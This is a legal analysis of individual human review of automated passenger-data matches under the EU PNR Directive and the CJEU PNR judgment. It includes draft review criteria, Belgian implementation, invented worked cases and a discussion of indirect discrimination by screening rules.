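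Units could also confine machine learning to research. The Directive lets them analyse bookings to create or update criteria, so an algorithm might suggest a pattern that analysts investigate and write up as an ordinary rule. This seems the safest use under the judgment, because the reviewer receives a rule in words. But the Court's limits on storage let units keep most passengers' bookings for only six months, so developers who used older records would have many suspects and few ordinary travellers to compare them with. If they also treated past confirmed matches as proof of guilt, the algorithm would mostly learn which passengers reviewers had found suspicious.

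### Three drafts of the same criteria

Neither the Court nor the European Data Protection Board has supplied model review criteria. The drafts below are illustrations for a rule that flags passengers who fly from São Paulo to Brussels, buy the ticket less than three days before departure and pay cash. The rule has flagged two women. One travels alone, returns after three days and has checked in 60 kilos of luggage. The other travels with two children, returns after five weeks and has one suitcase per person.

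A vague draft might consist of one sentence: "The reviewer shall examine each match carefully, having regard to all the circumstances, and forward it where further examination appears justified." This wording is unobjectionable, but no reviewer could breach it. A reviewer who confirmed both matches because the route is notorious would comply, and so would one who discarded both because most people on the route are innocent.

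A rigid draft would remove this uncertainty, but it would also lead reviewers to confirm every match: "Award one point each for a cash payment, a purchase within three days of departure, a listed route, and luggage out of proportion to the stay. Confirm the match at three points." Every reviewer would reach the same result, and an auditor could check the work in seconds. But both women would already have three points when the review began, because those are the facts that triggered the rule. The reviewers' part would be hard to distinguish from the purely symbolic involvement that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in the Uber case.

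Raising the threshold to four points would separate the two women correctly, but this would not require a reviewer, since the computer could count the fourth point itself. In general, a criterion that requires no judgement and uses data the computer can read belongs in the pre-determined criteria, where it also spares the traveller the human check.

A clear draft would tell reviewers what to look at and what they must be able to show, and leave the weighing to them:

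1. Identify the rule that produced the match and the offence it is meant to detect. Discard the match if the offence is not terrorism or serious crime, or has no link with air travel.
2. Check the facts that triggered the rule against the full record. Discard the match if one of them is wrong or meaningless, for example because the travel agency records every sale as cash.
3. Look for facts that the rule did not use, including the length of the stay, the luggage, the companions and the return journey. Write down those that strengthen the suspicion and those that weaken it.
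4. Give no weight to anything that indicates ethnic origin, religion or another protected characteristic. Report the rule if it appears to select people on that basis.
5. Confirm the match only if you can explain, from recorded facts, why this passenger may be involved in the offence when most people who fit the rule are not. Otherwise discard it.
6. If you are inclined to depart from the unit's treatment of similar cases, record the reason and ask a second reviewer.

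Under this draft, a reviewer would probably confirm the first match and discard the second. But if the children's tickets came from a different agency and someone had cancelled their return flights, she could record those facts and confirm the second match too. A fixed instruction to discard matches for anyone travelling with children would have prevented that, and smugglers who learned of it could recruit such travellers.

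Point 5 is stricter than the judgment. The Court requires facts that support a reasonable suspicion, but it did not say that they must go beyond the facts that triggered the rule. A match with a very specific rule might sometimes be enough, for instance if investigators have found that one courier network always uses the same agency, payment method and connecting airport. In such cases, a unit could attach a note to the rule explaining why its facts are enough. Without such a note, reviewers should require further facts, because even a good rule selects many innocent people.

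The draft does not guarantee that two reviewers will agree on a borderline case. Paragraph 205 requires uniform practice, which is more sensibly read as requiring reviewers to ask the same questions, use the same kinds of evidence and treat clear cases alike. It could also mean identical outcomes, but that reading would push units towards the points system and make review pointless. Written criteria matter because reviewers may bring different habits to the work. The Belgian unit, for example, draws staff from the police, customs, State Security and military intelligence.

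Database matches allow less discretion because a fixed rule can settle much of the question of identity. Under such a rule, reviewers confirm identity only if the document number agrees, or if the full name and date of birth both agree. Reviewers can apply this rule consistently, and it is specific enough to guide their decisions, but units need an exception for names with several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Reviewers must still use judgement to decide whether the alert behind the match concerns a sufficiently serious offence.

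### How much of the criteria to publish

Keeping pre-determined criteria secret makes them harder for traffickers to evade. If a unit published the rule in the example, traffickers would buy tickets four days ahead and pay by card. Secrecy also protects parts of the review criteria. Point 3 of the clear draft names the return journey, so a network that read it could book a five-week stay and change the flight later.

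However, if only the unit knows the criteria, travellers and their lawyers have no standard by which to judge its work, researchers cannot compare practice between countries, and units elsewhere cannot borrow a good draft. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that travellers must be able to understand the pre-determined criteria but need not see them before a case reaches court, and at paragraph 210 it extended this compromise to the review criteria.

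A unit could satisfy both interests by publishing only part of the document. It could publish the questions that reviewers ask, the standard for confirming a match and the instruction to ignore protected characteristics, because these would reveal little to a smuggler. The lists of typical indicators and innocent explanations, and the notes on particular rules, could stay confidential. The data protection officer and the national supervisory authority should have access to the whole document. Paragraph 212 expressly gives the officer access to the pre-determined criteria and the databases, and allows the authority to investigate them. Inspectors also need to read the review criteria, because otherwise they could not tell whether reviewers had followed them.

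A published summary of the review criteria can be short. Belgium's National Travel Targeting Center already issues an annual report on its work and results (*Jaarverslag NTTC 2024*), and a one-page summary would fit there.

### What states have done

In a 2020 review of the Directive, Commission staff found that every member state had transposed the duty of individual review. Units carried it out through internal procedures and computer systems that could hold back a match until someone had checked it. That finding predates the PNR judgment by two years. It shows that a human step existed, but it is little evidence of whether reviewers had objective criteria to apply. A state that had copied Article 6(5) into its law word for word, without writing any criteria, would have transposed the Directive correctly as most people then understood it.

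In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board reported that some member states had started to adapt but that there was "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the EU. It urged states to change both their practice and their laws. The Board named no countries and said the finding was based on what it knew. The finding covered the whole judgment, including storage periods and flights within the EU, so it does not show how many units lack review criteria. The Board reissued the statement in July 2026 to correct a footnote, but did not update the assessment.

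The Board said little about review itself. It repeated that units must not send on a match without grounds for reasonable suspicion, and recommended that reviewers recheck the offence's link with air travel, which the unit should already have checked before screening. It also asked states to look beyond the maximum penalty when they separate serious from ordinary crime. A unit could include each of these points in its criteria.

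Belgium, where the PNR case began, has a well-documented record. On 12 October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of the national passenger-data law of 2016 and upheld the rest on condition that the authorities interpret it in line with the PNR judgment. According to the court's summary, the unit must review each automated match within 24 hours, under clear and precise rules that guarantee a uniform practice. The court read this safeguard into the existing law, so it applied without new legislation, and made the unit and the competent authorities responsible for observing it.

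In February 2024, seven members of parliament introduced a bill to repair the law, limited to what was strictly necessary. Its explanatory notes, in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016* (Verherstraeten, Rigot and colleagues, 2024), state that the unit is already applying the interpretations that the two courts imposed. They add that it "will" adopt new procedures and update its existing ones for this purpose, so it is unclear how much the unit had written by then. The notes promise that staff will always examine each automated result by hand for a reasonable suspicion and a link with international transport. Under an internal procedure they mention, the head of the unit approves every set of pre-determined criteria in advance.

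None of these promises about review became law. The committee's text, the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016* (2024), amends the article on screening before travel only by deleting wording. The full chamber adopted that text unchanged on 2 May, as the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016* (2024) records.

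The same law is far more precise about police requests for bookings that the unit has stored. An authority must state the circumstances that justify its request, the offence and its link with international transport, and the objective facts behind its suspicion. An independent body must approve the request beforehand, or within 48 hours if it is urgent. The difference follows from the 2023 judgment, in which the Constitutional Court annulled part of the article on requests, so parliament had to replace it. The court upheld the screening provisions on condition that they were interpreted in a particular way. But parliament's wording for requests would have suited reviewers' decisions almost as well.

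Whether this satisfies the PNR judgment depends on which paragraph one applies. Under paragraph 206, the unit sets the review criteria, so internal procedures can comply if they really contain such criteria. Paragraph 205 is more demanding because it requires the state to lay down the rules. Belgium can reply that the Court expressly required "national legislation" for the choice of databases and pre-determined criteria (paragraph 180) and did not repeat the phrase for review. But the requirement of "clear and precise rules" comes from a line of cases about the legislation that permits an interference with privacy. It is meant to protect people against abuse by the authority that handles their data, and an authority can rewrite its own procedures whenever it likes. This argument seems stronger than Belgium's. A short statutory article listing the questions that reviewers must answer would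 have settled the point.

The 2024 law gave reviewers one firmer rule. The unit may process bookings only for terrorist offences and for listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the offence must have an objective link with international transport. A royal decree is to list the corresponding Belgian offences as a reference for the unit and the competent authorities. Verherstraeten and colleagues argued that publishing this list would improve transparency for citizens and make supervision easier. They accepted that the list could not be complete because the gravity of an offence often depends on the circumstances, so reviewers will still have to decide some cases themselves.

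The Belgian data protection authority examined the draft decree in *Avis n° 107/2025* (Autorité de protection des données, 17 October 2025). It also asked about the 2024 bill and learned that the parliamentary committee had decided, because of the urgency, not to request its opinion. The authority replied that it can be required to give an opinion within five working days in urgent cases, and that parliament should have consulted it. It added that it has no power over the unit's own processing of passenger data, so scrutiny of the internal procedures on which Belgium relies falls to other supervisors.

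## Reviewing one match, step by step

A reviewer has six legal questions to answer before deciding whether to forward an automated match. They come from separate passages of the PNR judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union and from the PNR Directive, and the Court did not prescribe an order. It makes sense to start with those that can end a review quickly, because every further look at a booking intrudes on the passenger's privacy. Paragraph numbers in the table refer to the judgment, which *CJEU Case C-817/19*, an entry on the website of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists as ECLI:EU:C:2022:491.

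| Question | Legal source | Sign of a poor check in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this the same person? | Directive, Article 6(5); paragraphs 203 and 206 | The note mentions the name and no other detail |
| 2. Is the alert lawful, current and of a permitted kind? | Paragraphs 187–192 | The access log shows that the reviewer never opened the alert |
| 3. Is the offence terrorism or serious crime, rather than ordinary crime? | Directive, Article 3(8) and (9); paragraphs 151–152 | The note gives a heading such as "fraud" but no conduct |
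| 4. Does the offence have an objective link with air travel? | Paragraphs 153–157 | The only link on record is that the suspect is taking a flight |
| 5. Do the facts support a reasonable suspicion? | Paragraphs 198 and 204 | The reason copies the computer's rule, and nothing in the passenger's favour appears |
| 6. Is there reason to think the result discriminatory? | Paragraph 204 | The answer is an unexplained "no" in every file |
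| 7. Forward or discard? | Directive, Article 6(5) and (6); paragraph 204 | The reason is "to be safe" or "cannot be excluded" |

The first two questions are worded for a database match. For a rule match, the reviewer asks instead whether the facts that triggered the rule are correct and whether the rule meets the conditions in paragraphs 194 to 201. Failing any one question is enough to discard a match. Even when the suspicion is strong, a match fails if the offence is minor or if the reviewer has reason to believe that the screening was discriminatory.

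### A name on the wanted list

The first of two invented cases begins with a booking from Montreal to Brussels in the name of Peter Jansen. Thirty hours before departure, the computer finds the same first name and surname in the Schengen Information System, under an alert for arrest. The booking contains a telephone number, a travel agency and an itinerary, but no birth date, because the passenger has not checked in yet.

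Peter Jansen is a common name in Belgium and the Netherlands, so the reviewer cannot tell whether this is the wanted man. If she forwarded the match now, she would only be repeating the computer's reason as her own. She does not have to discard it yet, because the airline will send more data when the flight closes. Meanwhile, she can examine the alert.

The alert must come from one of the permitted databases of persons or objects "sought or under alert" (paragraph 188). Competent authorities must manage these databases or, for EU and international ones, use them in their work against terrorism and serious crime (paragraph 192). An airline's list of unruly passengers or a bank's list of suspected fraudsters therefore does not qualify. The judgment has no separate rule that an alert must be current, but this follows from its wording, since a man whom the police arrested last month is no longer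 sought. Paragraph 189 also requires regular review of the databases, as the Directive does for pre-determined criteria. The reviewer therefore opens the alert itself, in case the issuing state has withdrawn it since the software last updated its copy.

The Schengen system also contains alerts for missing people. According to the European Commission, several member states would like to use passenger data to find missing people, including children, but the Directive does not cover this. A match with an alert for a missing child would pass the third question only if the facts pointed to a listed offence such as kidnapping, and the suspicion would then fall on the adult travelling with the child.

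Jansen's arrest alert is still in force, but it does not show what offence it is for, so the reviewer cannot assume that the offence is serious. Such alerts are often based on a European Arrest Warrant, which a state may issue for an offence with a maximum penalty of as little as one year, or for a sentence of as little as four months. For an offence to count as serious crime, the PNR Directive requires a maximum penalty of at least three years and a place among the 26 categories in Annex II. These include organised and armed robbery but not ordinary theft.

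She asks the authority that issued the alert, which replies that Jansen took part in an armed robbery of a jeweller in Antwerp. If it had replied that he still had to serve five months in prison for shoplifting, she would have had to discard the match, even if she were certain that he was the passenger. Reviewers find this uncomfortable. National authorities told the Commission that officers usually have a duty to act when they come across an offence, and that some apparently minor crimes, such as pickpocketing, can be the work of organised networks that also traffic people. Evidence of trafficking in the particular case would bring the match within the Directive, but a general belief that pickpockets work for traffickers is not enough.

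The robbery also needs a link with air travel. Some offences, such as drug trafficking, hijacking and the smuggling of migrants, are by their nature likely to have a direct one (paragraph 154). Robbery is not among the examples, but an indirect link also counts (paragraph 156), for instance where an offender uses a flight to prepare the crime or to escape prosecution afterwards. The link must be with the offence itself. The Court cannot have meant only that the suspect is travelling by air, since that is true of everyone whose booking the unit receives.

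The European Data Protection Board requires evidence of this link, not just a police officer's purely subjective expectation. A detective's remark that gangs like this one usually fly out the same night is only an expectation, whereas an investigation file showing that Jansen boarded a flight to Montreal the morning after the robbery is evidence. The Board's definition of an indirect link is looser, because it includes cases in which passenger data could help to detect or prosecute the offence. On its own, that definition would cover almost any crime, since police can find nearly any fugitive through his booking. The Board's examples, which repeat the Court's, are a better guide.

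Two careful reviewers could still differ if the file showed only that Jansen was living in Canada a year after the robbery. One might reason that he almost certainly crossed the Atlantic by air. The other might agree but object that nobody knows when or why he left, so the flight may have had nothing to do with escaping prosecution. The second reviewer would be right to ask the investigators for more information before treating the link as established.

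When the flight closes, the airline sends the passport details it collected at check-in. The passenger was born on 11 March 1979 and has a Dutch passport. The alert is for a Belgian born on 3 November 1979 with a different passport number. All three differences suggest that the passenger is a different person with the same name.

The dates, however, are 11/03 and 03/11, so someone may have reversed the day and month. Passengers who check in online type in these details themselves, as Commission staff pointed out, whereas a scanner at the airport reads them from the passport. A namesake born in the same year has only about a one in 365 chance of having the reversed birthday. A careful reviewer might therefore want border police to compare the passenger with the photograph in the alert.

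Another reviewer would answer that a typing error explains the date but not the nationality or the passport number. To keep the match, the reviewer would also have to assume that Jansen was using a false or second passport, and the file contains no evidence of that. This second argument is stronger, though it would fail if the alert recorded that Jansen had used Dutch papers before. Wrongly discarding the match would also do limited harm here, because border guards will normally check the passport against the Schengen system when the passenger arrives from outside the Schengen area. On a flight within that area they usually would not, and the airline may not have collected passport details. Reviewers of matches on those flights therefore have less information and more reason to fear a mistake.

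If the passport numbers had matched, the reviewer could have settled the question of suspicion quickly, because a warrant for a named man is among the strongest grounds a unit receives. The reviewer would still have had to consider discrimination. Paragraph 190 requires authorities to enter people in these databases on objective and non-discriminatory grounds, and a reviewer could not ignore signs in an alert that an entry failed to meet this requirement.

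She discards the match and records the three differences. Article 12(5) lets the unit store this negative result only until it deletes the underlying booking, normally after six months. If Jansen's namesake flies to Brussels once a year, a reviewer may have to clear him every time.

### An expensive route and three suitcases

The second match comes from a rule for finding drug couriers. The rule selects passengers from certain South American airports whose route is much longer and more expensive than the usual one and whose luggage does not fit the length of their stay. A man travelling alone from Lima to Brussels has connections in Panama City and Istanbul. His ticket cost €2,900, about €1,700 more than the usual journey through Madrid, and he has paid for three suitcases for a four-day visit.

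Nobody doubts who he is, so the reviewer starts by checking the facts. Before check-in, the booking can show only the luggage he has paid for, and some fares include several bags whether or not the passenger brings them. The second transfer confirms that he has checked in three suitcases weighing 66 kilos. She then checks whether the rule is out of date. If an airline had recently started selling cheap connections through Istanbul, a route that was odd when the analysts wrote the rule might now be ordinary.

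The next two questions are easy to answer for drug trafficking. The Court described it and several other listed offences as "inherently and indisputably extremely serious" (paragraph 149), and carrying drugs in a suitcase on an aircraft is a crime committed through air travel. But three suitcases for four days would also fit someone bringing knitwear to sell in Brussels without declaring it. If the facts suggested only this, the reviewer would have to ask whether evading customs duty is serious crime.

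Annex II includes fraud against the EU's financial interests, and a national law may punish customs fraud with three years or more, so the match could meet the formal conditions. Paragraph 147 ties broad headings such as "fraud" to specific offences in national or EU law, so the reviewer would first have to identify one. She would then face the problem described in paragraph 151. The Directive refers to the maximum penalty, so a law that covers both a trader's undeclared jumpers and a million-euro tax fraud can bring the jumpers within the Directive's scope, although they are ordinary crime. The European Data Protection Board wants states to look beyond that maximum but does not name the other features to consider. The sum involved, the sentence that courts usually impose and any sign of an organised group would be sensible ones. On that approach, a few thousand euros' worth of jumpers would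 not qualify, even with a direct link to the flight, because the offence has to pass both tests.

The reviewer therefore needs facts that point to drugs. The Court did not define reasonable suspicion, but under paragraph 204 the unit must not forward a result if the review finds nothing capable of supporting such a suspicion "to the requisite legal standard". The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, gave a usable definition for arrests in *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v United Kingdom* (1990). It required facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. Forwarding a match is less drastic than an arrest, so a reviewer may need somewhat less, but she still needs facts that somebody outside the unit could assess. The fact that a rule selected the passenger would not satisfy such an observer, who would want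 to know what the rule had picked up and how often it was right.

Annex I also includes the history of all changes to a booking. This history shows that the man bought a ticket through Madrid three weeks earlier for €1,200. Two days before departure, the airline cancelled the flight from Lima to Madrid, and his travel agency rebooked him the same afternoon. Public flight information confirms the cancellation. He did not choose the long route, and the fare was high because he was booked into the last seats.

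The luggage remains unexplained, and the reviewer notices that both tickets were bought with a card in somebody else's name. This could be relevant, since traffickers have bought couriers' tickets with stolen cards, and the Commission cited such a case to justify its proposal for the Directive. But relatives and employers also pay for tickets, and people who visit family abroad often take presents.

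Here too, two careful reviewers could reach different results. One might confirm the match because heavy luggage and a third party's card both fit what investigators know about couriers. The other would discard it because the analysts built the rule on couriers who deliberately chose an expensive detour, and this man did not. The rule's past successes are therefore weak evidence about him, and heavy luggage and third-party cards are common among innocent travellers. Discarding the match seems right on these facts. The answer would change if the history showed that the agency had moved him to the longer route while the Madrid flight was still operating. He, or someone acting for him, would then have paid €1,700 to avoid Madrid, and an objective observer would want to know why.

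A reviewer who looked only for confirmation of the match would probably have missed the cancellation. She would have seen the third party's card in the payment field and stopped there. Her note might contain nothing false, but its weakness would still be visible. It would include no ordinary explanation that she had considered, and the access log would show that she never opened the booking's history. A reviewer could also make the opposite error by finding the cancellation and discarding the match without checking the luggage or the payment.

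### What the reviewer may look up

The Directive does not list the sources a reviewer may consult, but its other rules set some limits. She may read the whole booking, except data revealing matters such as religion, ethnic origin or health, which the unit must delete on receipt. She may check timetables, fares and cancellations, because doing so discloses nothing about the passenger. For a database match, she may read the alert and contact the authority that issued it.

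She may also ask other Passenger Information Units for help. Article 9(2) lets a unit request another unit's passenger data, and the results of any screening already done, if it gives reasons and needs them for a specific case. For the man from Lima, the Spanish unit might have a record of earlier trips through Madrid. Those trips could suggest regular family visits or repeated short stays with heavy luggage, and the difference could matter more than anything in the present booking. She cannot routinely ask the airline for additional transfers, because Article 8(5) reserves these for a specific and actual threat.

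It is less clear whether a reviewer may look up the passenger in a search engine, a social network or a general police file. Paragraph 187 limits the databases that the unit may use for automated processing, but paragraph 188 refers more broadly to the databases with which it may "compare" bookings, which could include a search by hand. The Court's objection to profiling people solely because they intend to fly (paragraph 184) also applies here, since a reviewer with a search engine can profile passengers one at a time. The safer reading is that she should not run these searches. If she already has a reasonable suspicion, she can forward the match and leave further enquiries to police officers, who have their own legal powers. If she has none, searching the internet until she finds grounds for suspicion would reverse the order that the judgment requires.

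### Forwarding and discarding

Under paragraph 204, the unit must check one more thing before the reviewer forwards a result, and hold the result back if it has reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory outcome. The reviewer does not need proof of discrimination, and the duty applies even if she reasonably suspects the passenger. If the Lima rule in practice selected almost only people of one ethnic origin, and the man's travel agency had indeed moved him off the Madrid flight for no apparent reason, she would have grounds to suspect him but would still have to hold back the result. However, she could rarely recognise such a pattern from a single file.

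A match that passes all six questions can still be pointless to forward. If Jansen were the wanted man but were flying home under an extradition order, escorted by two police officers, the alert might still be active even though nobody needed to act on it. Other matches require only a small action. Some Schengen alerts require a discreet check, in which officers may record where a person has travelled without stopping him.

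Forwarding a match "to be safe" is probably the hardest error to resist. If a reviewer discards a match and the passenger turns out to be a terrorist, her name is on the decision. If she forwards an innocent person, she will probably face no consequences and may never learn what happened. She can also tell herself that the police will check the passenger anyway. But if the officer at the airport assumes that the unit had good reason to send the name, each is relying on a judgement that the other has not made.

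The file usually contains a phrase such as "involvement cannot be excluded". This is true of every passenger on the aircraft, so it does not explain why the reviewer forwarded one of them. Paragraph 204 requires the reviewer to justify forwarding a match. Uncertainty may justify further work, such as waiting for the second transfer or asking the issuing authority a question. If the uncertainty remains after that work and the reviewer can point to no fact that supports it, she has to discard the match.

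Once a confirmed match reaches the police or customs, paragraph 208 requires them to consider the reviewer's result and, where applicable, prefer it to the computer's. The two can conflict even though a discarded match should never leave the unit, because a reviewer may agree with only part of the computer's result. If a colleague had confirmed the man from Lima because of his luggage and the card, but noted that the airline had caused the detour, customs officers could not treat the route as suspicious merely because the rule flagged it.

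A conflict can also arise when a reviewer changes her mind. Suppose a colleague had forwarded Jansen's name based on the first transfer, and the airport police had planned an arrest. If the passport details then showed that the passenger was someone else, the unit would have to correct the result, and the police would have to follow the correction even if the computer still displayed a match. Paragraph 208 concerns the result from the booking, so it would not prevent border guards from acting on a separate hit when they scanned his passport.

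The preference applies only between the reviewer and the computer, so it does not oblige officers to act on every match a reviewer confirms. Paragraph 209 requires the competent authorities to ensure that both the automated processing and the individual review were lawful. Officers cannot do this if they receive only a name and the word "confirmed". A bare result would technically satisfy Article 6(6), but to satisfy paragraph 209 too, the unit should include the reviewer's reasons and the facts that weighed against them.

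If customs officers lawfully opened the three suitcases to look for cocaine and found only undeclared knitwear, they could charge the man under customs law. Article 7(5) preserves national powers over other offences that come to light during enforcement action after a match. A reviewer who suspected only undeclared knitwear would still have to discard the match, because no enforcement action would have begun.

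## Checking matches for discrimination

A reviewer can usually identify a passenger, or the offence an alert concerns, from the booking and the alert, but to recognise discrimination she often needs to know how the software and her colleagues have treated thousands of other passengers. EU law still requires every review to include a check for discrimination. In paragraph 203 of the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave individual review two purposes, to remove false positives and to exclude discriminatory results. Paragraph 206 requires review criteria that let staff do both.

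### How far the ban reaches

Article 6(4) of the PNR Directive requires the Passenger Information Unit to apply its pre-determined criteria without discrimination. The criteria may "in no circumstances" be based on race, ethnic origin, religious or other beliefs, political views, trade union membership, health, or sex life or orientation. Article 7(6) forbids the police and other competent authorities to base decisions on the same characteristics. Article 21 of the Charter more broadly prohibits discrimination on "any ground", including sex, colour, language, property, disability and age. A rule that selected men under 30 would therefore fall outside the list in Article 6(4), but the state would still have to justify it under the Charter.

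A rule discriminates directly if it flags passengers because their records describe them as Muslim. A rule that flags everyone who flies to Jeddah in the weeks of the pilgrimage discriminates indirectly, because it selects mostly Muslims without using religion as a criterion. At paragraph 197, the Court read the words "in no circumstances" as covering indirect discrimination too.

Elsewhere in EU equality law, an employer or landlord may defend a neutral rule that affects one group more than others by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Paragraph 197 does not mention this defence and requires criteria that do not put people with protected characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Read literally, it would exclude most rules based on a route, because passengers from Lagos, Tel Aviv and Oslo differ in ethnic origin and religion. The Court is very unlikely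 to have meant that, since it accepted criteria about how people travel in paragraph 199. A more workable reading would allow a difference only if evidence of crime explains it and no narrower rule would do nearly as well. But a passenger's lawyer could credibly argue from the wording that no justification is available.

The ban also covers wanted lists. Paragraph 189 requires units to compare bookings with these lists in a non-discriminatory way, and paragraph 190 requires authorities to add people to them on objective and non-discriminatory grounds. If a police force stops young men of one ethnic group more often than others, it will probably enter more of them in its files. Screening will then produce more matches for that group, even though the software treats every name alike. The risk is smaller for arrest alerts, which are normally based on a warrant from a judge or prosecutor, than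 for alerts for discreet checks, where the police have more discretion.

Name matching can affect some communities more than others even when the list is unbiased. In some communities a few surnames are very common, and names from Arabic and several other scripts have more than one spelling in the Latin alphabet. If the software accepts near matches and the booking lacks a birth date, passengers from these communities will match a wanted person's name more often. Reviewers will discard most of these matches, but they will still have studied the same families' records again and again. A unit can reduce the problem by holding back name-only matches until the airline sends a birth date.

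### What one file can show

A reviewer can see some discrimination in a single file. The rule may name a protected characteristic, or a colleague's note may treat a trip to a religious festival as suspicious. She can also ask whether she would confirm the match if a passenger with a different name had the same last-minute ticket and heavy luggage. This helps her check her own assumptions, but it does not test the rule that selected the file.

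Suppose a unit uses a rule to find drug couriers. The rule selects passengers who buy their tickets late from one of five travel agencies and check in heavy luggage. Three of the agencies are in neighbourhoods where most people belong to ethnic group B, and most travellers from that group use those three agencies. Officers search everyone whose match the unit confirms. Over six months the rule produces the results below.

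| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers on the flights | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Automated matches | 160 (0.2%) | 400 (2%) |
| Confirmed matches, followed by a search | 40 (0.05%) | 100 (0.5%) |
| Searches that found drugs | 8 | 8 |

Passengers from group B were ten times as likely to be searched, but an inspector who read the 140 confirmed files one at a time would find nothing wrong. Each file contains a late ticket, heavy luggage and some further fact, such as a stranger's payment card. The reviewers also look even-handed, because they upheld a quarter of the matches in each group.

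Officers found drugs in only 8% of their searches of group B, against 20% for group A, which suggests that the unit sent on weaker cases against group B. The unit could reply that, relative to group size, officers found drugs on four times as many passengers from group B. But they also searched that group far more often, and more searches usually find more drugs. The difference in success rates is still only a warning sign, because a few very strong cases can raise one group's average.

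Testing whether a narrower rule would have worked is more informative. Analysts could run the rule again on the same bookings with one more condition, a stay of less than a week. Suppose this leaves 100 matches in group A and 120 in group B, and still selects 14 of the 16 couriers. The original rule then produced 340 extra matches, 280 of them in group B, to find two more couriers. That would be hard to justify on any reading of paragraph 197. Even the narrower rule selects passengers from group B nearly five times as often as the others, so its lawfulness would depend on whether paragraph 197 allows a justification.

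Nobody in the unit can draw up this table, because bookings have no field for ethnic origin and Article 13(4) of the Directive prohibits processing data that reveal it. A reviewer sees one passenger at a time. The head of the unit sees 560 matches and 140 confirmations, a discard rate of 75%, which looks healthy. The data protection officer and the national supervisory authority can read the rule and notice that three of the agencies are in similar neighbourhoods, but they have no figures by group. Customs officers may notice who keeps appearing in the search room without knowing which rule selected those passengers.

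Outside researchers, for example from a university or a national equality body, could collect much of the missing data without handling any booking records. They could give a sample of passengers on these flights an anonymous form asking about their origin, where and when they bought their tickets, and how long they were staying. People whom officers had just searched could fill in the same form. The researchers could use the answers to estimate the first and third rows, and customs could add the results of the searches. The second row would stay empty, because passengers whose matches a reviewer discards never learn of them.

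Another weakness of the survey would be that only about 28 passengers in a sample of 5,000 would fit the whole rule. The researchers could show how closely the use of a listed agency is associated with ethnic origin, but they would learn little about the conditions in combination. The finding about agencies might still be enough to make the analysts review the list.

### Filters and proxies

National authorities reported that the units' computer systems block or delete sensitive data even if an airline sends them. A 2020 European Commission staff document concluded that this made it impossible to design criteria based on race, religion or the other characteristics on the Directive's list.

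According to the same document, which drew on an assessment of national laws completed in September 2019, four member states had not correctly transposed the ban on discriminatory criteria or criteria based on sensitive data. Five had left out the competent authorities' duty to respect non-discrimination in their decisions. The document does not name the states, and they may have corrected their laws since. Leaving out the duty does not make discrimination lawful, because the Charter binds states whenever they implement EU law. But officers usually work from the national text, which did not mention the duty in those five states.

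A filter removes data that state a sensitive fact, such as a request for a kosher meal or a wheelchair. It leaves proxies, which are ordinary details that tend to accompany such a fact. In the invented rule, the travel agency is a proxy for ethnic origin. Real rules can have the same problem, since national authorities told the Commission that their indicators include routes and travel agencies known to serve traffickers. The Advocate General in the PNR case also mentioned names, addresses and travel dates that coincide with religious holidays.

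A unit could not remove all proxies without making the data useless, because it needs names to search for wanted people and routes to recognise most kinds of trafficking. It can, however, check what each proxy adds. For example, a travel agency is evidence if traffickers use it because its owner helps them, but it mainly identifies a neighbourhood if it appears in past cases only because many people there buy their tickets from it. Analysts can tell which is more likely by comparing the agency's share of confirmed cases with its share of all bookings on the route.

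The filter can also make discrimination harder to detect. A unit that has deleted every request for a religious meal cannot check whether a rule selects mostly passengers who made one. There is still a reason for the filter, because officials who could see the requests might use them against passengers.

### Nationality

Article 6(4) does not list nationality, although units often have this information. Annex I of the Directive includes any advance passenger information the airline has collected, such as nationality, sex and date of birth.

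Article 21(2) of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds of nationality within the scope of the EU treaties. But the Court of Justice held in 2021, in case C-930/19, that this provision does not cover differences in treatment between EU citizens and citizens of other countries. Article 21(2) would therefore be an obstacle to a rule that singled out French passports, but not to one that singled out Peruvian passports.

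A Peruvian passenger could argue instead that the rule discriminated by ethnic origin. The Court made that argument harder in *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017). A Danish credit company had asked a Danish citizen for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. The company had treated everyone born outside a large group of countries the same, so the burden did not fall on a particular ethnic group. A passenger challenging a rule aimed at one nationality would have a stronger case if she had figures showing that one ethnic group underwent most of the searches.

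The European Convention on Human Rights may help her more. Article 14 covers "national or social origin", and since *Gaygusuz v Austria* (1996) the European Court of Human Rights has required very weighty reasons for differences in treatment based only on nationality. But the Court allows states more latitude in immigration control, and a government would probably argue that airport screening is part of that.

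The best objection to a nationality rule may be that it is too broad, rather than that it breaches equality law. Paragraph 198 of the PNR judgment allows only criteria that target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect. Most citizens of any country have nothing to do with terrorism or serious crime, so a rule based on nationality alone would select far too many people to meet this standard.

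Units are more likely to use nationality as one indicator among several. The Hague Court of Appeal ruled on a similar practice in February 2023. Dutch border police had used ethnicity, together with other indicators, to choose people for checks near the border, and the state defended the use of ethnicity as a possible sign of nationality. The court prohibited selecting people even partly by ethnicity. The ruling concerned ethnicity, so it does not bar nationality as an indicator, but it weakens the argument that a suspect indicator becomes acceptable when combined with others.

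### A critique of the Court's safeguards

Haitsma (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, credits the Court with addressing discrimination at every stage of screening, from the data to the officer's final decision. He also welcomes its narrow reading of the "general remarks" field, where airlines might record dietary preferences or requests for assistance. He criticizes the Court for overlooking some risks and, for the others, telling units what to achieve but not how.

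The Court treated unverified bookings as a cause of wrong matches, but Haitsma argues that it missed how poor data also affects the rules. Analysts studying how traffickers travel have incomplete bookings and few successful cases to work from, so they may rely on officers' experience, which can include bias. This adds substantially to the Court's reasoning, because a reviewer who corrected every misspelt name could still be applying a biased rule.

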